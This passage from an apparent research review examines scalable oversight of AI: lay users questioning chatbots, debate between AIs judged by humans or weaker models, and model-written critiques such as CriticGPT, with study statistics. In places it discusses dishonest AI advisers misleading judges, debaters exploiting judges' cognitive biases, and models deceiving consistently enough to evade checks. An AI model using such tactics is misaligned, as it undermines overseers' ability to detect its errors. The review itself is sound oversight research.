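Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have used a simpler strategy on the exam questions, answering those they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest. A person who does this can beat both the model and their own unaided score without noticing any of the model's mistakes.

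The length of the conversations cannot prove that the simpler strategy helped. People ask more about hard questions and also get more of them wrong. So longer conversations would tend to end in wrong answers even if every extra message helped a little. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the simpler strategy probably contributed to the gains.

A rough calculation, which comes from neither paper, shows that it could account for nearly all of the gain on MMLU. Suppose that participants know the answers to a share k of the questions and guess among the four options on the others. Then

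accuracy alone = k + (1 − k) / 4

For this to equal 57.2%, k must be about 43%. Now suppose that the same people answer what they know and accept the model's answer on everything else. If the model is right on a share m of the questions, then

accuracy with the model = k + (1 − k) × m

With m at 57.2%, this gives a predicted score of about 75.6%, and the participants scored 75.4%. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives a k of about 31% and a predicted score of about 72%, below the participants' 76.8%.

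The close match on MMLU depends on some doubtful assumptions. The calculation assumes that people either know an answer or have no idea, that they can always tell which, and that the model is equally accurate on the questions they know and the questions they don't. But the same questions may be hard for both people and models. If the model was right on 67% of the questions that people knew and only 50% of the others, its overall accuracy would be about the same, but the prediction would fall to about 71%, which would mean the participants' questioning added something. On the other hand, participants may have got better answers out of the model than the plain prompt did. If the model was as accurate for them as it was with careful prompting, the prediction rises to about 80%, which is higher than they scored.

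The gap of nearly five points on QuALITY may mean that participants caught some of the model's mistakes, which is plausible because they could check quotations against the story. Recchia and colleagues argue that participants' own knowledge would not have helped on this task, since nobody had time to read the whole story. But the gap has other possible explanations. If the prediction uses the model's accuracy under careful prompting, it rises to about 77%, almost exactly what the participants scored. With four people and 100 questions, a difference of five points could also be chance.

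The formula also shows why the strategy would be of little use to an overseer of superhuman AI. It can be rewritten as

accuracy with the model = m + k × (1 − m)

The second term is the share of questions that the model gets wrong and the person already knows, which is the gain over always accepting the model's answer. On MMLU, it is about 18 percentage points. With a model that is right 95% of the time, it would be about two points if people still knew the answers to 43% of the questions that the model got wrong. They would probably know fewer, because a better model's remaining mistakes tend to be on subjects that lay people don't know either.

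### When participants don't know the answers

Recchia and colleagues therefore ran two experiments with questions that lay people could rarely answer. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI's own answer was right for 75% of the questions.

In the first experiment, 192 people from an online recruitment platform each answered four questions, one on each subject. They answered, talked to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and answered again, without access to the web. The researchers told them that the AI was usually but not always right, and taught them the techniques that Bowman's participants had found helpful, such as clearing the conversation and asking again. Before the conversation, half of the participants could also read two arguments written by the AI, one for each answer. These were meant to make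 them seriously consider that the AI's preferred answer might be wrong.

Talking to the AI raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but always accepting its answer would have given them 75%. People who saw both arguments scored 73% and the others scored 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who had seen both arguments were right more often. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result needs a further test.

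These figures imply that participants did worse than the AI because the right answers they rejected outnumbered the mistakes they caught. Each participant saw exactly one question that the AI had originally got wrong, and they answered 72 of these 192 cases correctly. To end up with 71% overall, they must have rejected about 103 of the AI's 576 right answers. By the break-even formula for the deference baseline, people who judge like this would improve only on an AI that is right less than about 68% of the time.

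Even the figure of 72 overstates how many mistakes people caught. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the AI argued for the right answer this time and stuck to it. In another 40, participants did something closer to oversight, drawing contradictory statements out of the AI or piecing the answer together from several replies. The last 12 were mostly lucky guesses and slips. So some lay people can find mistakes by questioning an AI, but the researchers warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceives competently or whose false beliefs are consistent with one another.

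The researchers also tried to pass on good questioners' strategies. They gave GPT-3.5 a participant's conversation and told it to imitate that person's strategy on 72 new questions. The best result, 84.9% against the model's usual 75%, came from imitating a participant who had held unusually long conversations. Recchia and colleagues think this worked mainly by giving the model more steps in which to correct itself. If so, the participant had found a useful way to get better answers from the model, which is a different skill from telling when it is wrong.

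### Research that confirmed wrong answers

The second experiment gave people more time and let them use the web. The 106 participants were freelancers who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. For each question, they first estimated the probability of each possible answer. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated the probabilities again. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without being allowed to use AI, and gave their final probabilities.

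Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. One Lojban question, for example, asked for the better translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral. GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meanings of the two verbs that differed between the options.

The lists did not help. People who received them were right on 73% of the questions, compared with 74% for people who did not. A third group of ten people, who did the research without seeing any answer from the AI, was also right on 73%. GPT-4's own answers were right on 75%, so the research made people no more accurate than accepting those answers unchecked would have.

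Scores varied far more in the group of ten than in the other groups. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. This is what one would expect if seeing the AI's answer pulls people towards the AI's level of accuracy, which raises the scores of weak researchers and lowers those of strong ones. However, ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers held good researchers back.

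Participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One participant who had received a wrong answer wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and added that they could have been 100% sure of it.

Finding nothing against an answer is good evidence for it only if the search would probably have found something had the answer been wrong. Goldman's likelihood ratio measures how strong this evidence is. Suppose a non-specialist finds no contradiction 95% of the time when the answer is right, and 80% of the time when it is wrong, because they don't know what to look for. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2. If they began 75% sure of the answer, an unsuccessful search should leave them about 78% sure. A legal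 specialist who would miss the contradiction only 10% of the time could go from 75% to about 97%. Participants searched like the non-specialist, but some drew conclusions that only the specialist's search would justify.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Alternatively, the information that is easiest to find on these questions may have misled both GPT-4 and the participants. The research had some value, since people's confidence rose less when the AI was wrong than when it was right.

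The quality of the lists may have been part of the trouble. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to steer a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. In the first wave of the experiment, people with the lists did slightly worse than people without them. The researchers then changed the instructions and offered participants in the second wave a $15 bonus for each correct answer, and the difference disappeared.

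Both experiments used simple methods, two-option questions and models that are now old. Recchia and colleagues say their negative results provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general, and that the bias might be weaker with better methods or expert judges. But the second experiment was a generous version of looking things up for yourself, as careful users are often told to do, because most users will not spend 20 minutes on a question and are not paid to.

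### What users leave out

In all of these experiments, someone had already written the question and listed the possible answers, one of which was correct. A patient, however, has to decide what to ask and what to mention. The medical trial by Bean and colleagues tested this step, and much of the information got lost there.

When the models had the full text of a scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, they named one only 66% to 73% of the time, partly because participants left out symptoms. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included a relevant condition, so even when the AI had mentioned one, participants left it out roughly half the time.

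Some of the second loss occurs because people shorten a list they cannot judge. The models mentioned about two conditions per conversation, while participants listed only 1.33 on average and seem to have chosen them little better than at random.

The participants also had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time. Participants using them chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. Most people in every group chose wrongly, and on average they underestimated the urgency. Always following the models' advice would have had limited value, because the models were wrong in more than four cases in ten.

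Several participants mainly asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" This resembles the true-or-false technique from Bowman's experiment. A student who asks about all four answers to an exam question will include the right one. Patients have no list of options to work through, so one who asks only about stress may never hear about a haemorrhage.

The models also made mistakes. One told a participant to call an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, recommended the Australian emergency line, although everyone in the trial lived in the UK. But the researchers also saw users steer a conversation away from the AI's mistakes and reach a good result. Lay people can do this when they recognise the mistake, as anyone in Britain would with an Australian emergency number.

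### Newer models

The models in the trial date from 2024, and later work has mostly tested newer systems on their own. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), one evaluation found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, told patients in more than half of the emergencies tested to see someone within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice also changed when family or friends played down the symptoms, mostly becoming less urgent.

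Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that this evaluation was too much like an exam. It made the AI pick one of four lettered answers and did not let it ask clarifying questions, which real chatbots can do. The researchers gave 17 scenarios to five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both in the exam format and as patient-style messages. They attribute the failures to the format rather than the models' ability.

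This is a good reason to distrust the exam-style figure, but it does not show how real patients would do with the same models. The writer of a test message chooses which details to include, while the student in the headache scenario might never have mentioned that the pain came on suddenly. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with an AI that played the patient, the simulated patients identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. Their scores also did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

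Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an older study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses, based on the referral letter and the patient's history, matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A chatbot that took a history as well as those doctors did could recover much of what patients leave out, but patients would still have to decide whether to believe its answers.

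## Do non-experts judge better after hearing two AIs argue?

Someone who questions a single AI has to find its mistakes alone. Debate gives that job to a second AI, which is equally knowledgeable and wins by exposing the first one's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. In the simplest version, two AIs answer the same question and then take turns making statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI won. Anything that raises one AI's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

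Training rewards the AIs for winning, so it will teach them honesty only if honest answers tend to win. The proposal therefore depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false account consistent with everything the opponent may bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. The judge only has to recognise the flaw when the opponent points it out. The claim fails if the judge can't follow the refutation, or if a bogus objection to a true answer sounds as convincing as a valid one.

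Irving and colleagues add that no debate is needed after training, because the AI can simply state its answer. A lay user of such a system might never see an argument. In most experiments, researchers instead show judges a debate between existing models and count how often the judges pick the right answer. This tests the judge's part of the scheme and is close to what a user could do with two chatbots.

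A judge in a debate between AIs is in the position of Goldman's novice, who hears two experts contradict each other and may learn something from which one can answer the other's evidence. Levy objected that winning an argument may show only skill at arguing. This objection is much weaker when the debaters are two copies of the same model, because they are equally skilled, though the model may still argue better for some answers than for others.

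### A debate about a story the judge cannot read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used short science-fiction stories in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The debaters read the whole story. The judge saw only a question, two possible answers and whatever the debaters wrote, which could include short quotations that the software had verified.

In an invented example of a debate under these rules, a pilot refuses to land at a colony, and the judge must decide why. Debater A has to argue for the correct answer, that the pilot means to sell the colony's cargo elsewhere. Debater B has to argue that the pilot fears disease. The judge starts by giving each answer a 50% chance of being correct.

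Each debater writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. A quotes a line in which the pilot works out what the cargo would fetch at another port. B quotes his radio message: "There's fever down there. I won't risk the crew." B's quotation answers the question more directly, so the judge moves to 70% for B and asks A to explain the fever. A replies with the next sentence of the story, in which the pilot switches off the radio and laughs, because the colony has not had a case of fever in years. B answers that the laugh was nerves. The judge moves to 90% for A and ends the debate.

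The judge had no way of knowing that the sentence after the radio message mattered. A had read the story and had a reason to look for it. If B had been a lone consultant, the judge would have learned of the sentence only by happening to ask the right question. Once A quoted it, the judge could understand it without help, and the software confirmed that it was in the story.

Michael and colleagues scored their judges by the formula

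judge's score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the right answer, and t is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. The best strategy under this rule is to state one's real confidence. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. The judge in the example, who continued once and finished at 90%, scores about −0.20. The same judge would have scored about −1.74 by stopping after the opening statements, with only 30% on the right answer.

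### The first human judges

The earliest human experiments found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text were no more accurate with the arguments than without them. This format left no room for rebuttal, so the same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges again did about equally well with and without the arguments.

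Michael and colleagues let the judge ask questions and decide when to stop, and recruited skilled debaters. Nineteen people took part, including 12 students from New York University's debate team. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters. Judges had almost no basis for choosing an answer beforehand, since their initial confidence was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. The baseline was assigned consultancy, in which one human adviser could use as many words per round as the two debaters together.

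Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and in 74% of 96 consultancies. If debate and consultancy worked equally well, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). The researchers estimate that a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answer keys.

Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, even though debaters revealed less of the story, 3.5% on average against 5.8% for consultants. Consultancies also took longer, at 4 rounds against 2.7. The difference seems to lie in which passages the judge saw. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong judgment, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. When judges of debates were wrong, the most common problem was that the honest debater had overlooked helpful evidence (46% of mistakes). In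 a third of these mistakes, the judge had stopped too soon, either after one round or immediately after changing sides.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of 87 AI debates and 80% of 76 AI consultancies. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations it had already given, and it did badly at persuading judges of wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. When human consultants defended the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

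Michael and colleagues find the direction of these figures encouraging. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debates and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancies. This could mean that more skilled debaters help judges find the truth, while a more skilled lone adviser is better at misleading them. But neither change is statistically significant, and people differ from GPT-4 in more than skill. The comparison between debate and consultancy is also slightly imperfect, because the team began collecting debates in February 2023 and developed the consultancy baseline only in June.

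Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested the effect of skill more directly, with AI debaters and a text hidden from the judge. Carro and colleagues report that debates between stronger models helped weaker models judge, that human judges benefited substantially, and that accuracy rose further when the researchers selected for persuasiveness in the debaters. Both sides became more persuasive, so the side arguing for the truth must have gained more. A lone adviser has no opponent to counter its persuasiveness, and in the experiment mentioned earlier, which Recchia and colleagues cite, stronger consultants made judges less accurate.

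All of these studies hid a text from the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the text, which suggests that part of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than assessing it.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People usually come to a public controversy with a view already. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific mainstream on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks, before and after a debate or an assigned consultancy. GPT-4o played all the advisers and had scientific references to cite, and participants could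 question it over three rounds. Each protocol had 448 sessions.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy moved it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The two groups of judges reacted to consultancy in opposite ways:

| Judges' view of COVID-19 | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

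Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Among mainstream judges, it finished 15.2 points ahead of consultancy, in which a lone adviser argues for one answer. That is a clear difference, but among sceptics the lead was only 4.7 points, which could be chance (p = 0.2). About half of debate's lead among mainstream judges therefore came from consultancy making them less accurate. When a consultant argued for a wrong answer to a mainstream judge who had started out right, the judge stayed right only 39.5% of the time.

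Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy, where they heard only one adviser. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a judge stated and the outcome, counted as 1 if true and 0 if false. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy. Even after debate they were overconfident, especially when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

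The published breakdown of the consultancy sessions makes it possible to compare the judges' accuracy with that of simply believing the adviser. Judges ended up with the right answer in about 84% of the sessions in which the consultant defended it, and in about 37% of those in which the consultant opposed it. By the break-even formula for the deference baseline, people who judge like this do better than the adviser only if the adviser is right less than about 70% of the time. The break-even point for Recchia and colleagues' participants, who judged quite different questions, was about 68%.

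The evidence is somewhat weaker than the number of sessions suggests, because the same 68 people took part in all of them, each judging several claims. The claims also came from published science with a settled answer, and both debaters could cite that science. A dispute in which the sources conflict would be harder to judge.

### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues chose topics that people know little about and showed each participant only one debate or consultancy. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of at most 100 words each. Participants could not look anything up.

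In one debate about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights. The false one was that it had paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. The debater on the true side pointed out that Concorde had entered service in 1976. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." No software verified either debater's facts here, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde could only go by which account sounded more plausible.

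Of 92 people who judged a debate alone, 41.3% had the right answer before it and 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028, corrected for the number of tests). Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4 did the reverse. Of 80 people in a consultancy, where they heard from a single adviser, 51.3% were right before and 48.8% afterwards. Although accuracy barely changed, 34 of them switched answers, 16 to the right one and 18 to the wrong one.

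The judges in the debate group began well below 50%, the score expected from guessing between two statements. This is partly because about half of them held a false belief about the general topic (for instance, that supersonic aircraft have never existed) that pointed them towards the false statement. But the other groups in the study were recruited in the same way and began close to 50%. A group that starts unusually low has more room to rise, and would drift up towards 50% even if some of its members merely changed their guesses. The debate group's final score of 57.6% is also modest. With 92 people, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the score is not clearly better than guessing. It is also not clearly better than the consultancy group's 48.8%. The two groups' changes in score differ by more, about 19 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 17.

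Better evidence comes from the people Carro and colleagues recruited to discuss the debates in groups. Before any discussion, they also read a debate and answered alone, and their accuracy started at about 50%. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% (p = 0.118) among those who would later talk with other people, and from 50.5% to 54.3% (p = 1.0) among those who would later talk with two AIs. Neither gain is significant by itself. But across all 324 people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from about 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people corrected and 25 misled. The paper does not report this combined result, which mixes groups recruited for different purposes. The result suggests that debate did help, but by about ten percentage points rather than sixteen.

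In another condition, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They scored 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but 58.4% is not significantly above chance.

Judges' starting beliefs still affected their accuracy after debate. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among judges who began with a true general belief. It rose more among those who began with a false one, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but remained below chance.

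### Votes, discussion and confidence

An overseer can use several judges instead of one. Carro and colleagues tested this after the fact by sorting people who had read the same debate into groups of three, 72 in all, and taking each group's majority vote. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for any of the human protocols (p = 0.028 for both gains).

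Part of this gain comes from the arithmetic of voting. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability q, then

probability that the majority is right = 3q² − 2q³

Before the debate, when judges are right 45% of the time, this gives about 43%. After it, when they are right 59% of the time, it gives about 63%. Voting strengthens whatever tendency the judges have, so a gain of 14 points per person becomes a gain of 20 points per group. Weighting votes by confidence adds little, raising the number of groups that were right from 45 of 72 (62.5%) to 47 (65.3%). The members' starting beliefs still mattered a great deal. Weighted votes were right in 86.1% of groups in which most members began with a true general belief, but in only 44.4% of groups in which most began with a false one.

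Discussing a debate with one another for three to ten minutes made people more confident but not measurably more accurate. Average confidence rose from 65.8% to 71.1%, while accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Consultancy had a similar effect, raising confidence from 57.4% to 73.4% with no gain in accuracy.

Confidence after a debate was more informative. Of the pooled judgments that Carro and colleagues analysed, 61.3% were right. Among the 27.6% made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were right. An overseer who is labelling thousands of answers could keep only these confident judgments, but a patient with one question doesn't have that option. Low confidence after hearing both sides might still be a good reason for the patient to ring a doctor.

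Even judges who claimed at least 85% confidence were right only 75% of the time. Michael and colleagues found similar overconfidence in judges of debates between humans, where those who claimed at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. Confidence might also become less informative if debaters exploit judges' biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetoric designed to exploit those biases moved verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

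### Weaker models as judges

Developers would like to replace human judges with a weaker AI that labels a model's outputs during training by judging debates between stronger AIs. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues found that this worked when the debaters could see an article that the judge could not. Without a hidden article, debate was little better than letting the judge answer directly. It could make the judge less accurate if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

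The results from 2026 are still mixed. Carro and colleagues gave the debates they had written for people to a range of models, which answered before and after reading them:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

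Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, are statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew the answers, so they could learn little from a debate, but the false side could still mislead them. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief.

Their tests with beliefs written into the judge's instructions fit this. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told to hold a false general belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%. With a true belief, debate raised it slightly, from 91% to 93%. Consultancy did the reverse, raising accuracy from 11% to 21% with false beliefs and lowering it from 92% to 75% with true ones. The model tended to give way to a single advocate, but when it heard two, it sided with the one that matched its instructions. Other models did better,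 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50% to 60% overall under the same treatment.

Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. When panels made up only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that combined different models from 58% to 64%, but it did not improve panels of seven copies of one model. Goldman's point about independence seems to apply here, since copies of one model share their mistakes. But the mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from the models alone.

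Elasky and colleagues tested debate as a source of reward labels, the verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect" that developers could use to train a model. A strong model, the proposer, gave a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, the judge, then decided whether the solution was correct, with no information hidden from it. The baseline was open consultancy, with the same proposer but no critic. This is a fairer comparison than assigned consultancy.

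They scored the judges by macro-F1. For each verdict, F1 is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and macro-F1 is the average of the scores for "correct" and "incorrect". This prevents a judge from looking good by approving everything. If the proposer is right 70% of the time, a judge who always says "correct" is accurate 70% of the time, but has an F1 of 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", for a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

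Debate beat consultancy for three of the five pairs of models and showed no benefit for the other two. The gain was 14.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro as debater and Gemini 3 Flash as judge, 15.7 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, and between 7.3 and 14.0 points for a pair of Qwen models, depending on the wording of the judge's instructions. In these three pairs, debate lowered the share of bad solutions that judges approved by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making them reject many more good ones. Approving bad solutions is the more important error for a developer to reduce, because it rewards the model for producing them.

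Elasky and colleagues trace the difference to two conditions. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling good solutions from bad, and the judge had to check what the critic said. In the pairs that benefited, judges worked through the solution themselves in more than 90% of the reviewed correct verdicts. In one pair that did not benefit, OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge did so in 82% of the reviewed consultancies but only 31% of the debates. After the critic spoke, the judge summarised the two sides instead of checking either. The explanation is a plausible hypothesis but not an established rule, because there were only five pairs and both conditions failed together in two of them.

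Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and leaving out the later rebuttals changed very few verdicts. For labelling answers, at least on code and puzzles, one independent objection was about as useful as a whole debate. The rebuttals might still help when debate is part of the training itself, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), but Elasky and colleagues did not test this.

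### What debate has to beat

When researchers report that debate works, they may mean that it beats an adviser who is wrong half the time, that it beats the judge's unaided answer, or that it beats simply accepting the model's answer. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

In most of the studies, human judges have done better with debate than with assigned consultancy. The advantage was clearest in the study by Michael and colleagues, which used human debaters, and the one by Rahman and colleagues, which used AI debaters. But assigned consultancy is a weak standard of comparison, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue.

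There is reasonable evidence that debate improves on people's own answers, but this depends on the task. Judges' accuracy rose from near 50% to 84% on questions about stories hidden from them, where almost any genuine quotation would help. It rose by around seven to ten points on COVID-19 claims and unfamiliar science, where no text was hidden. For AI judges, debate could raise or lower accuracy.

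Hardly any of the human evidence shows that debate works better than believing the model, and some of it suggests the opposite. Carro and colleagues do not report how often Claude Opus 4.5 would have picked the right statement alone. But the five commercial models in their table, all of which they regard as weaker, were right at least 85% of the time before reading any arguments. A participant who asked one of those models would probably have been right far more often than participants who heard a debate, 57.6% of whom were right, and more often than the best voting groups. Researchers made the debates difficult by forcing one side to defend a falsehood that the model would rarely have chosen. That is a sensible way to prepare for AI systems that an overseer can't trust, but it gives a lay user no reason to replace a direct answer with a debate.

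Debate could still help a user if judges recognised the right answer on enough of the questions the model gets wrong to make up for the correct answers they rejected. The human studies assign the sides in advance and do not report separate results for the questions the model would have answered correctly and those it would have missed.

The best evidence for the claim comes from Elasky and colleagues' study of AI judges, in which proposers gave their own answers. Accepting every solution would have been right 60% to 74% of the time. The proposer models were right 76% to 91% of the time when they checked solutions instead of producing them. In the three pairs that benefited, judges who read a critic's statement came within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so their labels were better than those from accepting every solution. But a developer could have got labels about as good by ignoring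 the judge and copying the critic's verdict. The weaker model is useful as a judge only if it can catch a critic that is wrong or dishonest, and the experiment barely tested this because the critics rarely invented objections.

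## Can critiques and small checks help people find errors they would miss?

In the debates that Elasky and colleagues ran between AIs, almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first objection. Other researchers have tried showing evaluators a critique, a model-written statement of what is wrong with an answer, without a debate. They hope that people will recognise flaws they would have missed.

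A logic puzzle shows why critiques and small checks might help. Suppose an AI has to label each of many statements true or false so that hundreds of conditions hold, each of the form "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Finding a solution can be very hard, but a person can check whether a proposed solution breaks a particular condition by looking up just three values. If a critique points to a broken condition, even someone who could never have solved the puzzle can see that the answer is wrong.

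A critique can't show that an answer is right, though. If the critic names no broken condition, there may be none, or the critic may have missed one. An evaluator who wants grounds for accepting an answer can instead split the work into checks small enough to perform and do enough of them.

### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, used puzzles like this as an artificial test, but their main task was summarising part of a text. In one example, the AI has to summarise the setting of a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself. It describes a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the story takes place in a video game, as the closing words, "Minecraft Steve", show.

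The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, trained their models on critiques that people had written. They then asked other people to find flaws in summaries, with or without critiques from a model. People with critiques found about 50% more flaws. In summaries that were deliberately misleading, they found the planted flaw 50% more often.

Most of the flaws that assisted people reported came directly from the model. The number of its critiques they used was about the same as the number of flaws unassisted people found, which implies that they added only about half that many of their own. They may have relied on the model and looked less carefully, or the model may have already listed flaws they would have found themselves.

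These people could read and understand the original text. The critiques pointed out things they had overlooked, which is easier than helping someone judge a subject they do not understand.

Larger models gave answers that were harder to criticise, but they were also generally better at criticising their own answers. Saunders and colleagues were more worried about the gap between a model's ability to detect flaws and its ability to describe them. They trained the same models to do both, and the gap did not clearly narrow as the models got larger. They conclude that the models may still have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques, and an evaluator can't use a critique to find a flaw it doesn't mention.

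### Bugs that reviewers missed

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied critiques of computer code rather than summaries. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques. This training could have failed because people who cannot find a bug may also be unable to tell whether a critique of the code is correct.

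To get round this, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and could easily see which ones had found the bug because they had inserted it themselves.

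In one test, ChatGPT had to write a function that opened files only from a directory called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's full path began with that name. CriticGPT wrote that someone could get round the check with a similarly named directory. For instance, the path of a file in "/safedir-private" also begins with "/safedir". Many people who can't program could follow this critique, but few would have thought of it.

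CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs and 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. The difference may be partly because the natural errors were easier for people to find, since a person had already caught each of them once. The inserted bugs were also closer to what CriticGPT had trained on.

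McAleese and colleagues do not claim that CriticGPT was better than the best human reviewers. They attribute the contractors' poor results mainly to short reviews, and less to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. The raters had a description of each bug when they compared critiques. An overseer must work out whether a critique is right without that description.

CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called "flawless". Most of the tasks in that data did not involve code, although CriticGPT had been trained mainly on code.

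### More errors found, more false alarms

CriticGPT sometimes invented bugs. Longer critiques covered more real problems, but were also more likely to contain invented or trivial ones. The researchers controlled this trade-off by generating 28 samples for each piece of code and choosing between the resulting critiques by

selection score = reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

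A larger value of λ favours longer critiques. The usual setting produced criticism of about four passages.

Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques did better on this trade-off, catching about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone while reporting fewer invented ones. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own. These contractors were experienced programmers who could run the code. Editing a critique this way is harder for someone who cannot tell a real bug from an invented one.

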